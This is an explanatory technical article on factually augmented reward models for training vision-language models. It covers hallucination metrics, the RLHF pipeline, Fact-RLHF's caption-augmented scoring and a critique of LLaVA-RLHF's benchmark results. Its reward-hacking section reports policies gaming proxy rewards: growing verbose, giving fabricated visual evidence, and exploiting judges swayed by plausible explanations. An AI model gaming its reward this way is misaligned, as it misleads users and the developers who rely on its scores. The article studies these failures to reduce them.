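# Factually augmented reward models for vision-language training

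## Why a reward model can miss invented details

Vision-language models, which write answers to questions about pictures, sometimes describe things that are not in the picture. Developers train them using reward models, which score the answers. An ordinary reward model uses only the picture and the answer, and it often gives invented details a high score. A factually augmented reward model also receives evidence about the picture, such as a caption written by a person, and can check the answer against it.

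A typical vision-language model has three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into a set of numerical vectors. A connector, sometimes a single linear layer, converts those vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then writes its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The language model has usually had far more training than its link to the image. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, point out that LLaVA, an open model of this design, was trained on only 150,000 synthetic dialogues about images, while the text-only model Flan was trained on over 100 million examples.

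A hallucination is a statement in a response that the image does not support. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) describe a model that captioned a photograph of a meal "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", although there was no fork. A second model, which predicted objects from the image alone, listed a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table. A third, which predicted the next word from the preceding words alone, ranked "fork" first. The error seems to come from patterns in language, since sentences about plates often mention forks whether or not one is on the table. This also makes it hard to catch. *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that a fabricated response can be fluent and plausible in context while contradicting the image.

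Rohrbach and colleagues also devised the usual way of counting such errors, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). It has two versions:

CHAIR_i = hallucinated objects ÷ all objects mentioned

CHAIR_s = captions with at least one hallucinated object ÷ all captions

Suppose a photograph shows a woman talking on a phone. One caption mentions a woman, a phone and a bench that is not there, and another mentions only the woman and the phone. One of the five mentions is false, so CHAIR_i is 0.20, and one of the two captions contains an error, so CHAIR_s is 0.50. The original version of CHAIR covers 80 kinds of object from COCO, a large collection of annotated photographs. A list of synonyms maps words such as "player" to "person", and an object counts as present if it appears in the image's object labels or in one of its human-written captions.

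CHAIR misses wrong colours, wrong counts and any object outside its list. In 2018 it was applied to one-sentence captions, whereas *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) applies CHAIR_s to descriptions of up to 512 tokens, where one invented object marks the whole description as faulty, so percentages from the two settings are not comparable. A model can also improve both CHAIR scores by naming fewer objects, so CHAIR should be paired with coverage, the share of the image's annotated objects that a response mentions.

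### Learning a reward from human choices

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns people's judgements of quality into a training signal. Developers begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example responses token by token. Annotators then look at an image, a prompt and two responses and pick the better response, and a reward model learns to give that response the higher score. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model writes its own responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the fine-tuned model towards higher scores. The model being trained in this stage is called the policy.

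The reward model is itself usually a vision-language model, with a layer that returns a single number in place of the layer that predicts words. For each comparison, training lowers the loss

−log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) )

where r is the score that the reward model gives to a response, together with its image and prompt, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) squeezes the difference between the scores into a probability between 0 and 1. With equal scores the loss is about 0.69. A lead of two points for the preferred response brings it down to 0.13, and a deficit of two points pushes it up to 2.13. The annotator's reason for the choice appears nowhere in the formula. If people chose accurate descriptions that also happened to be long, the reward model could lower its loss by learning to favour length.

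In the reinforcement learning stage, the algorithm maximises the average, over images and prompts, of

r(I, x, y) − β · D_KL( π(y | I, x) ‖ π_init(y | I, x) )

Here I is the image, x is the prompt and y is the policy's response. π is the probability the policy gives to each possible response, and π_init is the same for a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the policy has drifted from that copy. It is the average of log(π/π_init) over responses that the policy writes. The coefficient β sets how strongly drift is penalized. This penalty keeps the policy near familiar text, but it does not check facts. If the frozen copy already tended to describe a fork beside every plate, the policy can keep doing so with no added penalty.

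Most of this training uses one of two algorithms. One is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a separate value model to predict how much reward a response will receive, then raises the probability of responses that score higher than predicted. PPO also clips each update so that one batch of scores cannot change the policy much.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does not use a value model. It samples several responses to the same prompt and gives each one an advantage, A_i = (R_i − μ)/s, where R_i is the response's reward and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, with clipping and a KL penalty.

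### Reward hacking and shared blind spots

Both algorithms reinforce any output that scores well, regardless of why it does. Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a gap between the true objective, which nobody can compute, and the proxy used in training. Early in training, the true objective and the proxy tend to rise together. Strong optimisation then pushes the policy towards kinds of text that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the proxy is least reliable.

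In captioning experiments from 2018, Rohrbach and colleagues compared ordinary training with reinforcement learning on CIDEr, a score for how closely a caption matches human captions of the same image. For one model, TopDown, reinforcement learning raised CIDEr from 107.6 to 117.2, but it also raised the share of captions with an invented object from 8.4% to 13.6%. That share rose for three of the five models they trained both ways. A reward based on comparison with human captions can therefore fail to prevent hallucinations if the comparison does not penalise them enough.

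In a more recent controlled study, *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL models on image questions, some of them unsafe to answer, using a deliberately crude reward that favoured refusals. The smallest model's reward rose throughout training, but the quality of its responses ended about one point lower on a ten-point scale than before reinforcement learning. An evaluator model classed 42.6% of the responses as hacking. The share was even higher among responses that earned more reward than the starting model's, which suggests that training created failures beyond those the starting model already had. In one of the study's examples, from questions about charts, a response gives the right answer but supports it with fabricated visual evidence. The exact percentages deserve some caution because the evaluator was itself a vision-language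 model, though a larger one.

A reward model trained on human choices can also miss invented details, partly because it shares the policy's weaknesses. Developers usually initialise both from the same fine-tuned model, because that model can already process images. If the encoder and connector lose the difference between a fork and the edge of a napkin, the policy may write "fork" and the reward model cannot detect the error. In early experiments for their system LLaVA-RLHF, Sun and colleagues found that the reward model was weak and sometimes could not detect hallucinations in the policy's responses.

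A reward model can miss an invented detail because it misreads the image, or because it fails to apply information it can extract from the image when scoring. In *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) changed a visual detail in correct responses without changing the reasoning, then had models rank the two versions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B ranked 30.5% of the pairs incorrectly. In 14.0% of pairs, it also failed a direct question about the detail, so it had misread the image. In another 16.4%, more than half of the errors, it answered the direct question correctly but still misranked the responses.

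A model that makes little use of the image judges answers mostly by the quality of their text. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) sorted pairs of answers by whether people preferred the more informative one. When they did, GPT-4o agreed with the human choice 85.3% of the time. When people preferred the less informative answer, agreement fell to 26.3%, well below chance. Removing the image lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on that benchmark by about one percentage point, and none of the six models compared lost as much as five points on either of two benchmarks.

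Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, isolated the effect more tightly by holding the image, question and answer fixed and varying only the explanation that came with the answer. Across 14 models, the average rejection rate for wrong answers was 42.4% without an explanation and 29.7% with a plain justification. Deliberately persuasive arguments misled the models no more than plain ones did, so a policy would not need to discover any rhetorical trick. Persuasive explanations lowered the rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77% even on easy questions, which the models themselves answered correctly 93.2% of the time. The explanations also made the models accept more right answers, so overall accuracy fell by less than two points, which a developer watching only accuracy could easily miss. The two exceptions were Gemini 3.1 Pro,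 whose rejection rate for wrong answers rose from 61.5% to 67.7% with a plain justification, and GPT-5.6 Luna, whose rate rose from 28.1% to 38.5%.

These three studies tested general models prompted to act as judges, or judges that generate their verdicts as text. Reward models trained with the pairwise loss show a related weakness. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained such models on three sets of image-based preferences and reached 91.4% accuracy on held-out pairs from the same sets. Removing every image, in both training and testing, lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points, because the text of the responses was enough to predict the label. In one dataset, for instance, the rejected responses were good answers with hallucinations inserted, and the insertions left recognisable traces. On pairs from a different dataset, the accuracy of the models that had images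 dropped to 68.1%. A policy in training also writes text that is new to its reward model, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to the reward model's accuracy during that training.

### What extra evidence can do

The remedy is to give the reward model privileged context, meaning evidence about the image that the policy does not receive. If the policy had captions in its prompt during training, it could earn its reward by copying them, but users will later supply only an image and a question.

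*ContextRL* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) explains the problem using conditional entropy. Let C record whether a response is correct, and let T be the information available to the scorer when it assigns the score. The entropy H(C|T) is the uncertainty about C that remains given T. If H(C|T) > 0, the scorer cannot use T to distinguish some correct responses from incorrect ones, so even an ideal scorer must sometimes err.

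Suppose a scorer cannot distinguish between ten captions, of which eight are accurate and two mention a fork that is not in the image. It does best by accepting all ten, which gives two errors, and its uncertainty about whether each caption is accurate is 0.72 bits. If the scorer also sees a human caption that shows one of the two is false, perhaps because it mentions chopsticks, it can reject that one and accept the other nine. It then makes one error, and the average uncertainty falls to 0.45 bits. An irrelevant human caption would leave the average at 0.72 bits. Adding a human caption cannot raise the average, because an ideal scorer can ignore evidence that does not help.

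Lu and colleagues include the image itself in T. This is too broad for visual details, because a scorer that perceived the image perfectly could settle the question about the fork from the image alone, and a caption would add nothing. The argument works better if T includes only what the scorer actually extracts from the image.

The guarantee also holds only for an ideal scorer. A real one may misuse what it receives, and there is evidence of this from several directions:

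- **It may treat a partial reference as complete.** Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o write its own answer first and then judge others against it. It became better at rejecting informative but wrong answers, but it also began to reject correct details that its own answer had left out, and overall accuracy slipped from 66.5% to 65.1%.
- **It may disregard the reference.** In text-only question answering, *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that language models often fail to follow a supplied answer that conflicts with what they learned in training.
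- **The reference may be the wrong sort for the task.** *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), also on text, reports that a known answer raised a judge's balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.919 where each question had one correct answer. Where the reference was one acceptable summary among many, a judge that had it in place of the source article did no better than a judge with neither (0.552 against 0.565).

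The last result bears directly on images, because a photograph has many correct descriptions and people rarely mention everything in it.

Systems use several kinds of privileged context, and each item, such as one caption or one answer, is called a reference. Captions are short descriptions of the image, written by people. Rationales are brief human explanations of why an answer is right. Dataset answers give only the result, such as "yes", a number or a multiple-choice letter, while worked solutions add the reasoning. Object lists name what is in the picture and come from human annotations or from a detector, a separate model that locates objects. Some systems put this material in the reward model's prompt as plain text. Others pass it to a verifier, a program or model that judges the response by comparing it with the reference.

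## How Fact-RLHF puts captions into the reward model

The phrase "factually augmented" comes from LLaVA-RLHF, a vision-language model that Sun and colleagues released in 2023. In text-only work, developers had dealt with reward hacking by collecting new human comparisons as the policy changed. Sun and colleagues considered this expensive and saw no guarantee that more comparisons would make a reward model much better at checking images. Their method, Fact-RLHF, instead uses descriptions and answers that people had already written for other purposes. It puts the descriptions in the reward model's prompt and uses the answers in a fixed rule.

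### The training data

GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's synthetic training dialogues from captions and the positions of labelled objects, without seeing the images, and some of its statements had no basis in the picture. Sun and colleagues used 98,000 of these dialogues for supervised fine-tuning and kept 60,000 for the later stages. They added three sets of human-annotated data to the 98,000 dialogues: 83,000 yes/no questions about photographs from VQA-v2, 16,000 multiple-choice questions from A-OKVQA, which often require outside knowledge, and 23,000 captions from Flickr30k that link phrases to regions of the image. The resulting model, LLaVA-SFT+, was the starting point for both the policy and the reward model.

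The human comparisons used 10,000 of the held-back dialogues. For each one, a LLaVA model with 7 billion parameters (7B) generated new versions of the last answer at a sampling temperature of 0.7, which lets the wording vary. Twenty-eight workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, compared pairs of these answers. They first chose the answer with fewer hallucinations. If they saw a tie, they chose the one that was more helpful or less incorrect.

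One example that Sun and colleagues gave the workers shows how strictly accuracy came before helpfulness. Both responses explained why a couch was a good place for a cat to sleep, but one lost because it said the cat's front paws were tucked under its chest when they were in front of it. In another example, about skiing, both responses were accurate, so the more helpful one won.

The comparisons cost about $3,000, or $5,000 including trials, and agreement between workers on a separate set was 69%. One worker supplied 4,006 annotations, more than a quarter of the total if the reported average of 540 per worker is right, so the reward model partly reflects one person's judgement.

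For reinforcement learning, Sun and colleagues used the other 50,000 held-back dialogues, along with 12,000 questions from A-OKVQA and 10,000 from VQA-v2. They took only the first question of each dialogue, because later questions would have come with GPT-4's earlier answers in the prompt, and the policy would have had to continue from any details GPT-4 had made up.

### Adding captions to the scoring prompt

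The ordinary and the augmented reward model receive almost the same prompt, in this order:

| Position | Ordinary reward model | Augmented reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Image | Image |
| 2 | (nothing) | Factual information: five COCO captions or three A-OKVQA rationales |
| 3 | User's question | User's question |
| 4 | Policy's response | Policy's response |
| 5 | Score | Score |

The captions already existed. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015) describes the collection of 413,915 captions for 82,783 training images, with five people independently describing each image. For general questions about COCO photographs, Fact-RLHF joins the image's five captions into one block of text. For A-OKVQA questions, it uses the rationales instead.

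In this kind of language model, the vector for each token can draw only on what came before it. Because the captions precede the response, the model can relate each word of the response to them as it processes that word.

Sun and colleagues gave the reward model captions both when they trained it on the comparisons and when it scored the policy. If they had added captions only at scoring, the captions would have shifted the score in ways that training had not shaped, because the model's weights would have been fitted to prompts without them. A reward model trained with captions but scoring without them would have lacked evidence it had learned to rely on.

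The captions do not change the preference labels. Workers chose by looking at the image, and the form did not show them the captions. With the captions added, the pairwise loss becomes

−log σ( r(I, F, x, preferred) − r(I, F, x, rejected) )

where F is the factual text, which is identical for the two responses. Any part of the score that depends only on the image, the question and the captions is therefore equal on both sides and cancels in the subtraction. The reward model cannot lower its loss by learning, say, that photographs with long captions deserve high scores. Captions help only through their relation to the response, for instance when the response that people rejected conflicts with the captions and the one they preferred does not.

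It is hard to know how many of the 10,000 comparisons have captions that help the reward model predict the label. If the captions mention a black couch and the rejected response describes a wooden bench, a reward model with weak vision can lower its loss on the pair by learning to penalize the conflict. But if the responses differ about the cat's paws, a caption about a cat asleep on a couch doesn't help, so the reward model must either perceive the paws itself or find some other cue that happens to predict the label, such as length.

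*SALMON* (2023), a companion project on text-only models, pushed its reward model harder to use the extra text in its prompt. Sun, Shen and colleagues gave the model written judging principles, for example that a response should be concise. For each training example, they drew a random set of principles and reversed some of them. The label came from the principle that most clearly favored one of the two responses. The same response could win under one set of principles and lose under another, so a model that ignored the principles would often predict the wrong winner. In Fact-RLHF, no pair appears twice with different captions and different labels, so a reward model that ignored the captions could still do fairly well. Training pushes the model to use captions only through pairs in which they make the human choice easier to predict.

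### The reward model and the training loop

Like LLaVA, the reward model uses the CLIP image encoder and Vicuna, an open language model. It computes its score from the last token's vector, which is sensible because only that vector can draw on the image, the captions, the question and the complete response.

Fact-RLHF uses a 13B reward model even for the 7B policy. According to the paper, the 13B model takes images at 336 by 336 pixels and the 7B model at 256 by 256, though the name of the released 7B model suggests 224. The reward model therefore has a sharper image and a stronger language model than the 7B policy, in addition to the captions. The 13B policy starts from the same fine-tuned model as its reward model, so the reward model's only advantages over it are the captions and the human comparisons.

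Sun and colleagues trained the reward model for a single pass over the comparisons, to avoid overfitting, and held out 500 of them for validation. The model picked the human choice in 65% of these, which they describe as close to the 69% agreement between workers. That comparison is a little generous. If each worker independently errs at the same rate on every pair, 69% agreement implies that each is right about 81% of the time, so a reward model that always found the better response would match a single worker's choice that often. The 65% also measures the finished model, so it does not separate the effect of the captions from that of the larger language model.

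Reinforcement learning with PPO needs four models at once: the policy, its frozen copy, the reward model and the value model. The value model starts as a copy of the reward model, so both have 13 billion parameters even when the policy has 7 billion. To fit all four on one graphics processor, Sun and colleagues used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights fixed and, for each weight matrix, trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. They set the rank, the inner dimension the two thin matrices share, to 64, so adapting a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix means training about 524,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or about 3%.

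Each PPO step used 512 responses. Training made four passes over the questions, or about 500 steps, with a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵. Sun and colleagues set both γ and λ to 1, so later rewards were not discounted. Each token's advantage is then the total reward still to come minus the value model's prediction at that point. The reward model's score arrives only at the end of the response, so if a response mentions a fork that isn't in the image, the fork and the accurate words around it share the same final score. The policy has to learn which words lowered the score from many responses, some with the fork and some without.

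The KL coefficient β was 0.1 throughout. If every token in a 300-token response has become 5% more probable than under the frozen copy, the log ratio is 300 × ln(1.05), or about 14.6, and the penalty is about 1.5 points. That is significant compared with a reward of 2 for a right answer, but modest compared with some of the length penalties below.

### Rewards from fixed rules

The reward model's score is only part of the total. Leaving out the KL penalty, the reward for a response is

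R = r(I, F, x, y) + c + k · n/896 − 8u

where c is the correctness reward, n is the number of tokens in the response, k is a coefficient that depends on the type of question, and u is 1 for an incomplete response and 0 otherwise. The maximum length is 896 tokens, so an incomplete response is presumably one that reaches this limit before it ends.

The correctness reward applies to questions with a fixed answer, which is yes or no in VQA-v2 and a multiple-choice letter in A-OKVQA. A correct choice earns 2, and a wrong or irrelevant response earns 0. Sun and colleagues call this a correctness penalty, although it adds points for correct answers. The name makes little difference, because scoring correct choices 0 and other responses −2 would have the same effect in PPO.

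As a side effect, the rule rewards guessing. A policy that picks at random collects an average of 0.5 points on a question with four options and 1 point on a yes/no question. If it admits that it cannot tell, the rule presumably treats the response as irrelevant and gives it 0. Workers were instructed to value responses that express uncertainty, so the reward model may favour the admission, but to offset the rule it would have to do so by more than the guess's average points.

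The length term responds to a habit that Sun and colleagues had noticed: policies trained with RLHF write longer answers, and longer answers from vision-language models tend to contain more hallucinations. The first version of the paper by Sun and colleagues credits the idea of a length term to the SALMON project. The sign changed on the way, since in SALMON Sun and colleagues had used a length bonus. In Fact-RLHF the coefficient varies with the type of question:

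| Type of question | Coefficient k | Length term for 300 tokens | Effect of 20 more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | −10 | −3.3 | −0.22 |
| Detailed description | −40 | −13.4 | −0.89 |
| Complex reasoning | +2.5 | +0.8 | +0.06 |

The last two types exist only in the LLaVA data, so the questions with fixed answers presumably fall under the general coefficient. With that coefficient, the length penalty for 179 tokens cancels the reward for a correct choice, so a correct answer of 189 tokens and a wrong answer of 10 tokens receive about the same total from the rules. The penalty hardly matters for short answers, and it discourages the policy from adding a long explanation to a letter or a "yes".

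The length term is far stronger for detailed descriptions. Cutting a description from 300 tokens to 100 gains 8.9 points. To offset that, the reward model would have to score the longer version 8.9 points higher, which under the pairwise formula means a probability above 99.9% that people would prefer it. A reward model that picks the human choice 65% of the time should seldom assign a probability that high. Even one extra sentence of 20 tokens has to raise the score by 0.89, equivalent to a 71% chance that people prefer the description with it. The KL penalty discourages the policy from writing very short descriptions, but the rules alone clearly favour them.

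These large swings can also affect other questions, because Sun and colleagues normalised the advantages across each batch of 512 responses. If the detailed descriptions in a batch vary a lot in length, their rewards vary by many points, which increases the divisor applied to every response in the batch. A two-point difference on a multiple-choice question then has less influence on the update.

The length penalty is the same for true and false sentences, so a policy can reduce its hallucinations by describing less of the image, even without using the captions. For complex reasoning, the rule instead gives longer answers a small bonus, perhaps because they need room for an explanation. The bonus is at most 2.5 points, so the 8-point penalty for an incomplete response outweighs it if the policy runs on until the length limit.

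### One response, from image to reward

Sun and colleagues illustrate the method with a photograph of a restaurant sign. The caption gives the sign's text as "Javier's Tacos – Mexican Fast Food – Open 24 hours". The policy receives the image and a question but not the caption. It cannot read the sign clearly and answers "American Fast Food".

The augmented reward model receives the caption along with the image, the question and the answer. In one example, which involves reading a sign, "Mexican" in the caption conflicts with "American" in the answer, and the model scores the answer 0.0. An ordinary reward model would have to read the sign without the caption, and if its vision were as poor as the policy's, the answer would look plausible.

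The rule-based terms are then added to the reward. This question has no predetermined answer, so there is no correctness reward. If the answer takes four tokens and the question is classed as general, the length term is −10 × 4/896, or about −0.04. The response is complete, so the −8 penalty for incomplete responses does not apply. The total is about −0.04, minus the KL penalty.

A score of 0.0 is high or low only relative to the value model's prediction. The pairwise loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding five points to every score would not change the reward model's training. If the value model predicted 0.8 for this question, the advantage is about −0.84, and PPO makes "American Fast Food" a less likely response to this image. If another attempt said "Mexican fast food" and the reward model gave it 1.5, the advantage would be about +0.66, and PPO would make that answer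 more likely.

Over many images like this, the policy can learn that confident guesses about blurred text tend to score badly, but the update does not teach it to read the sign if its encoder has lost the letters. Sun and colleagues contrast this with supervised fine-tuning, using a picture of a menu from Roly's Café. An annotator who can read the menu writes the name as the target answer, and a model that cannot read it learns to produce names it cannot get from the image. Reinforcement learning scores the policy's own guess, so a wrong guess can lower its reward. The size of the penalty depends on whether the reward model detects the error.

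The taco sign is a favourable case because its caption transcribes the sign, whereas most COCO captions describe a scene in an ordinary sentence. If the five captions had said only that a lit sign hung outside a restaurant, they would not have contradicted "American Fast Food", and the reward model would have had to read the letters from the image.

### Which inventions the captions can expose

The content of the captions depends largely on the instructions given to their writers. Chen and colleagues asked for sentences of at least eight words that covered all the important parts of the scene and left out unimportant details. They told writers not to give people proper names, describe what might have happened before or after the picture, or imagine what someone in it might say.

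One of the published captions reads "A horse carrying a large load of hay and two people sitting on it." If a policy describes the load as firewood or puts one rider on the horse, the caption contradicts it. The same goes for a wrong main subject, activity or setting. But the policy might also write that the horse has a red bridle, that there is a dog behind it, or that the riders are on their way home from market. The caption neither supports nor contradicts these claims. Unless another of the five captions mentions the bridle or the dog, the reward model can check those details only against the image. The instructions ruled out the trip to market as a subject, and the image may not show whether it happened either.

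Silence can still be informative, depending on the object. Chen and colleagues measured how consistently people use a given word when describing the same image. Nearly everyone who sees an elephant mentions it, while an adjective such as "bright" comes and goes, and verbs and adjectives are in general less reliable than nouns like "elephant" or "tennis". They model this with a probability p that a person uses the word when the thing is in the image, and they assume that the writers choose independently and never mention what is absent. The chance that at least one of five captions contains the word is then

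1 − (1 − p)⁵

If each of five captions independently mentions an object in the image with probability p, the chance that at least one mentions it is above 99.9% for p = 0.9. So if a response mentions an elephant and none of the captions does, there is almost certainly no elephant. For p = 0.1, a plausible guess for a fork at the edge of a table, the chance is only 41%. Starting from even odds that the fork is there, five captions without a fork lower the probability to 37%, which is weak evidence that the response invented it. A reward model that treated both omissions alike would either accept invented forks or penalise real ones.

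The rationales for A-OKVQA questions are even narrower, since they only need to justify the answer. If the question is why people are carrying umbrellas and the rationales say that it is raining, they can help the reward model detect a response that gives the sun as the reason, but not one that correctly gives the rain and then mentions a bus that isn't in the image.

Captions are particularly weak for checking names, brands and the text on signs, because these details make an answer sound well informed but rarely appear in a general caption. In one example that Sun and colleagues present as a more helpful answer, the trained model says a photograph was taken in the baggage claim area of George Bush Intercontinental Airport in Houston, and adds that a large sign gives the airport's name. The human reference answer mentions only a slogan welcoming people to Houston, which has two major airports,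 so the name looks like a guess. A caption about travellers waiting with their suitcases would have matched most of the model's answer without contradicting the rest.

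## What the LLaVA-RLHF experiments show

In 2023, Sun and colleagues found that Fact-RLHF made a vision-language model's answers more helpful. The evidence that it made them more accurate is much weaker, and no experiment isolates the effect of the captions. Newer models have long outperformed LLaVA-RLHF, so its scores are now useful mainly as evidence about the method.

### How MMHal-Bench works

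Sun and colleagues wrote a test for hallucinations, MMHal-Bench. It has 96 questions about photographs from OpenImages, a large annotated collection. There are twelve questions of each of eight types: object attributes, absent objects, comparisons, counting, spatial relations, surroundings, full descriptions, and a mixed group that includes reading text. One question is whether the jam on some bread is strawberry. LLaVA answered yes, although the picture shows no jam.

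Each benchmark question was designed to make the original 13B LLaVA model hallucinate. This puts that model at a disadvantage, and it scored below the smaller 7B LLaVA (1.11 against 1.55, out of 6). Gains over the original 13B model therefore look larger than they would on ordinary questions.

A text-only version of GPT-4 scores the responses. It receives the question, the response, a human-written answer and a list of object categories in the image, such as "Lynx, Cat", but not the image. It writes a short explanation and then gives a rating from 0 to 6. *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026) explains that ratings of 0 to 2 mean the response contains a hallucination, and ratings of 3 to 6 mean it does not. In effect, a response without a hallucination earns three points plus up to three more for being informative, while a response with one earns only up to two points for being informative.

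Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people 94% of the time on whether a response contained a hallucination. The responses came from the 13B LLaVA and from IDEFICS 80B, another open model. GPT-4 rated 84% and 61% of their responses, respectively, as containing hallucinations, so a judge that always answered "hallucination" would have agreed with people about 72% of the time. GPT-4 did much better than that, but neither model was trained with Fact-RLHF, which might produce different kinds of errors.

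Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) concluded in *RLHF-V* that GPT-4 could not reliably detect hallucinations on MMHal-Bench because the text annotations were incomplete, so they had people label the responses instead. People found hallucinations in 65.6% of the 13B LLaVA-RLHF's responses, while GPT-4's figure for that model in the original LLaVA-RLHF paper was 57%.

Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs*, found that the judge also makes the opposite mistake, sometimes marking entirely correct responses as hallucinations because they contain more detail than the human answer. They kept the questions and the rubric but used GPT-4o as the judge and gave it the image as well, which reversed some results. For example, one of their training methods lowered the score of LLaVA 1.6, a later model, from 2.95 to 2.80 with the text-only judge but raised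 it from 2.75 to 2.99 with GPT-4o.

### Ordinary RLHF against Fact-RLHF

The main evidence for Fact-RLHF is an ablation, an experiment that changes parts of a method to see what they contribute. Sun and colleagues used a 7B policy throughout and tested it on three benchmarks besides their own. In LLaVA-Bench, GPT-4 rates the model's answers relative to those of text-only GPT-4. MMBench has multiple-choice questions on 20 abilities. POPE has yes-or-no questions about whether a given object is in the image, and a model's F1 score falls if it answers yes for absent objects or no for present ones.

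| Training of the 7B policy | Reward model | MMHal-Bench | LLaVA-Bench | MMBench | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | none | 1.8 | 86.3 | 52.1 | 82.7 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 7B | 1.8 | 87.8 | 50.8 | 82.7 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 13B | 1.8 | 93.4 | 48.9 | 82.7 |
| Fact-RLHF | 13B | 2.1 | 94.1 | 51.4 | 81.5 |

Most of the improvement on LLaVA-Bench came from the larger reward model, which added 5.6 points without any captions. Fact-RLHF added another 0.7. On MMHal-Bench, ordinary RLHF left the score at 1.8 with either reward model, and only Fact-RLHF raised it. Fact-RLHF also recovered most of what ordinary RLHF had lost on MMBench, but it did slightly worse on POPE.

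Sun and colleagues think ordinary RLHF failed on MMHal-Bench because the policy learned during PPO to earn more reward by writing longer responses instead of more accurate ones. This would be reward hacking, and it fits their observation that RLHF tends to make models verbose. However, they don't report the two models' response lengths, so the ablation itself doesn't confirm the explanation.

The gain on MMHal-Bench is also small. Fact-RLHF's unrounded score is 2.05, so it beats ordinary RLHF by between 0.2 and 0.3 points. The differences in Amirloo and colleagues' reversal were about the same size.

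### Higher scores without fewer hallucinations

The average score combines accuracy with informativeness, so it can rise while the model invents just as much. Sun and colleagues also report the hallucination rate, the share of responses that GPT-4 rated below 3:

| Model | Score, 7B | Hallucination rate, 7B | Score, 13B | Hallucination rate, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA | 1.55 | 0.76 | 1.11 | 0.84 |
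| LLaVA-SFT+ (before reinforcement learning) | 1.76 | 0.67 | 2.43 | 0.55 |
| LLaVA-RLHF (after Fact-RLHF) | 2.05 | 0.68 | 2.53 | 0.57 |

Supervised fine-tuning on better data produced the entire reduction in hallucinations from the original LLaVA to LLaVA-RLHF. Reinforcement learning then added one hallucinated response out of 96 for the 7B model and two for the 13B model. Since the rating combines points for informativeness and hallucination, its rise during reinforcement learning must have come entirely from informativeness. Over the 96 questions, the 7B model gained about 31 points for informativeness and lost 3 for the extra hallucination.

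This undercuts the paper's conclusion that Fact-RLHF "effectively minimizes hallucinated outputs". With 96 questions, a rate near 0.67 has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the test could have missed a modest reduction or increase. It is also possible that ordinary RLHF raised the rate and Fact-RLHF prevented that increase. Sun and colleagues give no hallucination rate for the ordinary RLHF model, so the comparison that would best test their claim is missing.

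The results by question type are not very informative. On questions about absent objects, the 13B model's average score rose from 1.75 to 2.67 after reinforcement learning, but the 7B model's fell from 2.08 to 1.83. Each type has only twelve questions, so a single answer can change an average by half a point.

The abstract also reports a 60% improvement on MMHal-Bench over other baselines. That figure is about right if the baseline is the original 7B LLaVA. LLaVA-RLHF's score of 2.53 is 18% higher than the 2.14 scored by InstructBLIP 13B, the strongest outside model in the comparison.

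POPE offers better evidence of a change in behaviour. Half of its questions are about objects that are in the image, so the rates at which a model wrongly confirms absent objects and wrongly denies present ones can be calculated from its accuracy and its share of "yes" answers. At 7B, reinforcement learning lowered the rate of wrong confirmations from about 14% to 9% but raised the rate of wrong denials from about 20% to 25%. At 13B, wrong confirmations fell from 8% to 5% and wrong denials rose from 24% to 27%. The models became more reluctant to say that an object was present, which helps with direct questions about absent objects. This caution did not lower the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench, where most answers are open-ended.

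### Separating the captions from the rules

Even if the gain on MMHal-Bench is real, the captions may not have caused it. Sun and colleagues introduced the captions and the rule-based rewards together, and they report no run with only one of them.

If the paper's explanation for the failure of ordinary RLHF is right, the length penalty is an obvious candidate for the cause of the improvement, since it works without captions. The recovery on MMBench probably came partly from the correctness reward, since both involve multiple-choice questions, and adding such questions to supervised fine-tuning had already raised the MMBench score by 9.8 points. The captions may have contributed to either result, but we can't tell from these scores how much.

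Sun and colleagues could have tested the captions more simply, with no reinforcement learning, by training a second reward model without captions and comparing the two on the same human choices. They report only the augmented model's accuracy, which was 65%. With 500 validation pairs, the standard error of that figure is about two points, so the comparison would probably have missed a small benefit but could have detected a large one.

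"Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF" comes closest to testing the augmented reward model on its own in a data-filtering experiment. It uses the reward model to score LLaVA's training dialogues, removes the lowest-scoring 30%, 50% or 70%, and fine-tunes a model on the rest. LLaVA-Bench scores were 81.8, 81.5 and 81.2, compared with 81.0 for the original 7B LLaVA. Results on MMHal-Bench, POPE and MMBench were largely unchanged. If the reward model had reliably detected invented details, removing the worst dialogues should have reduced hallucinations.

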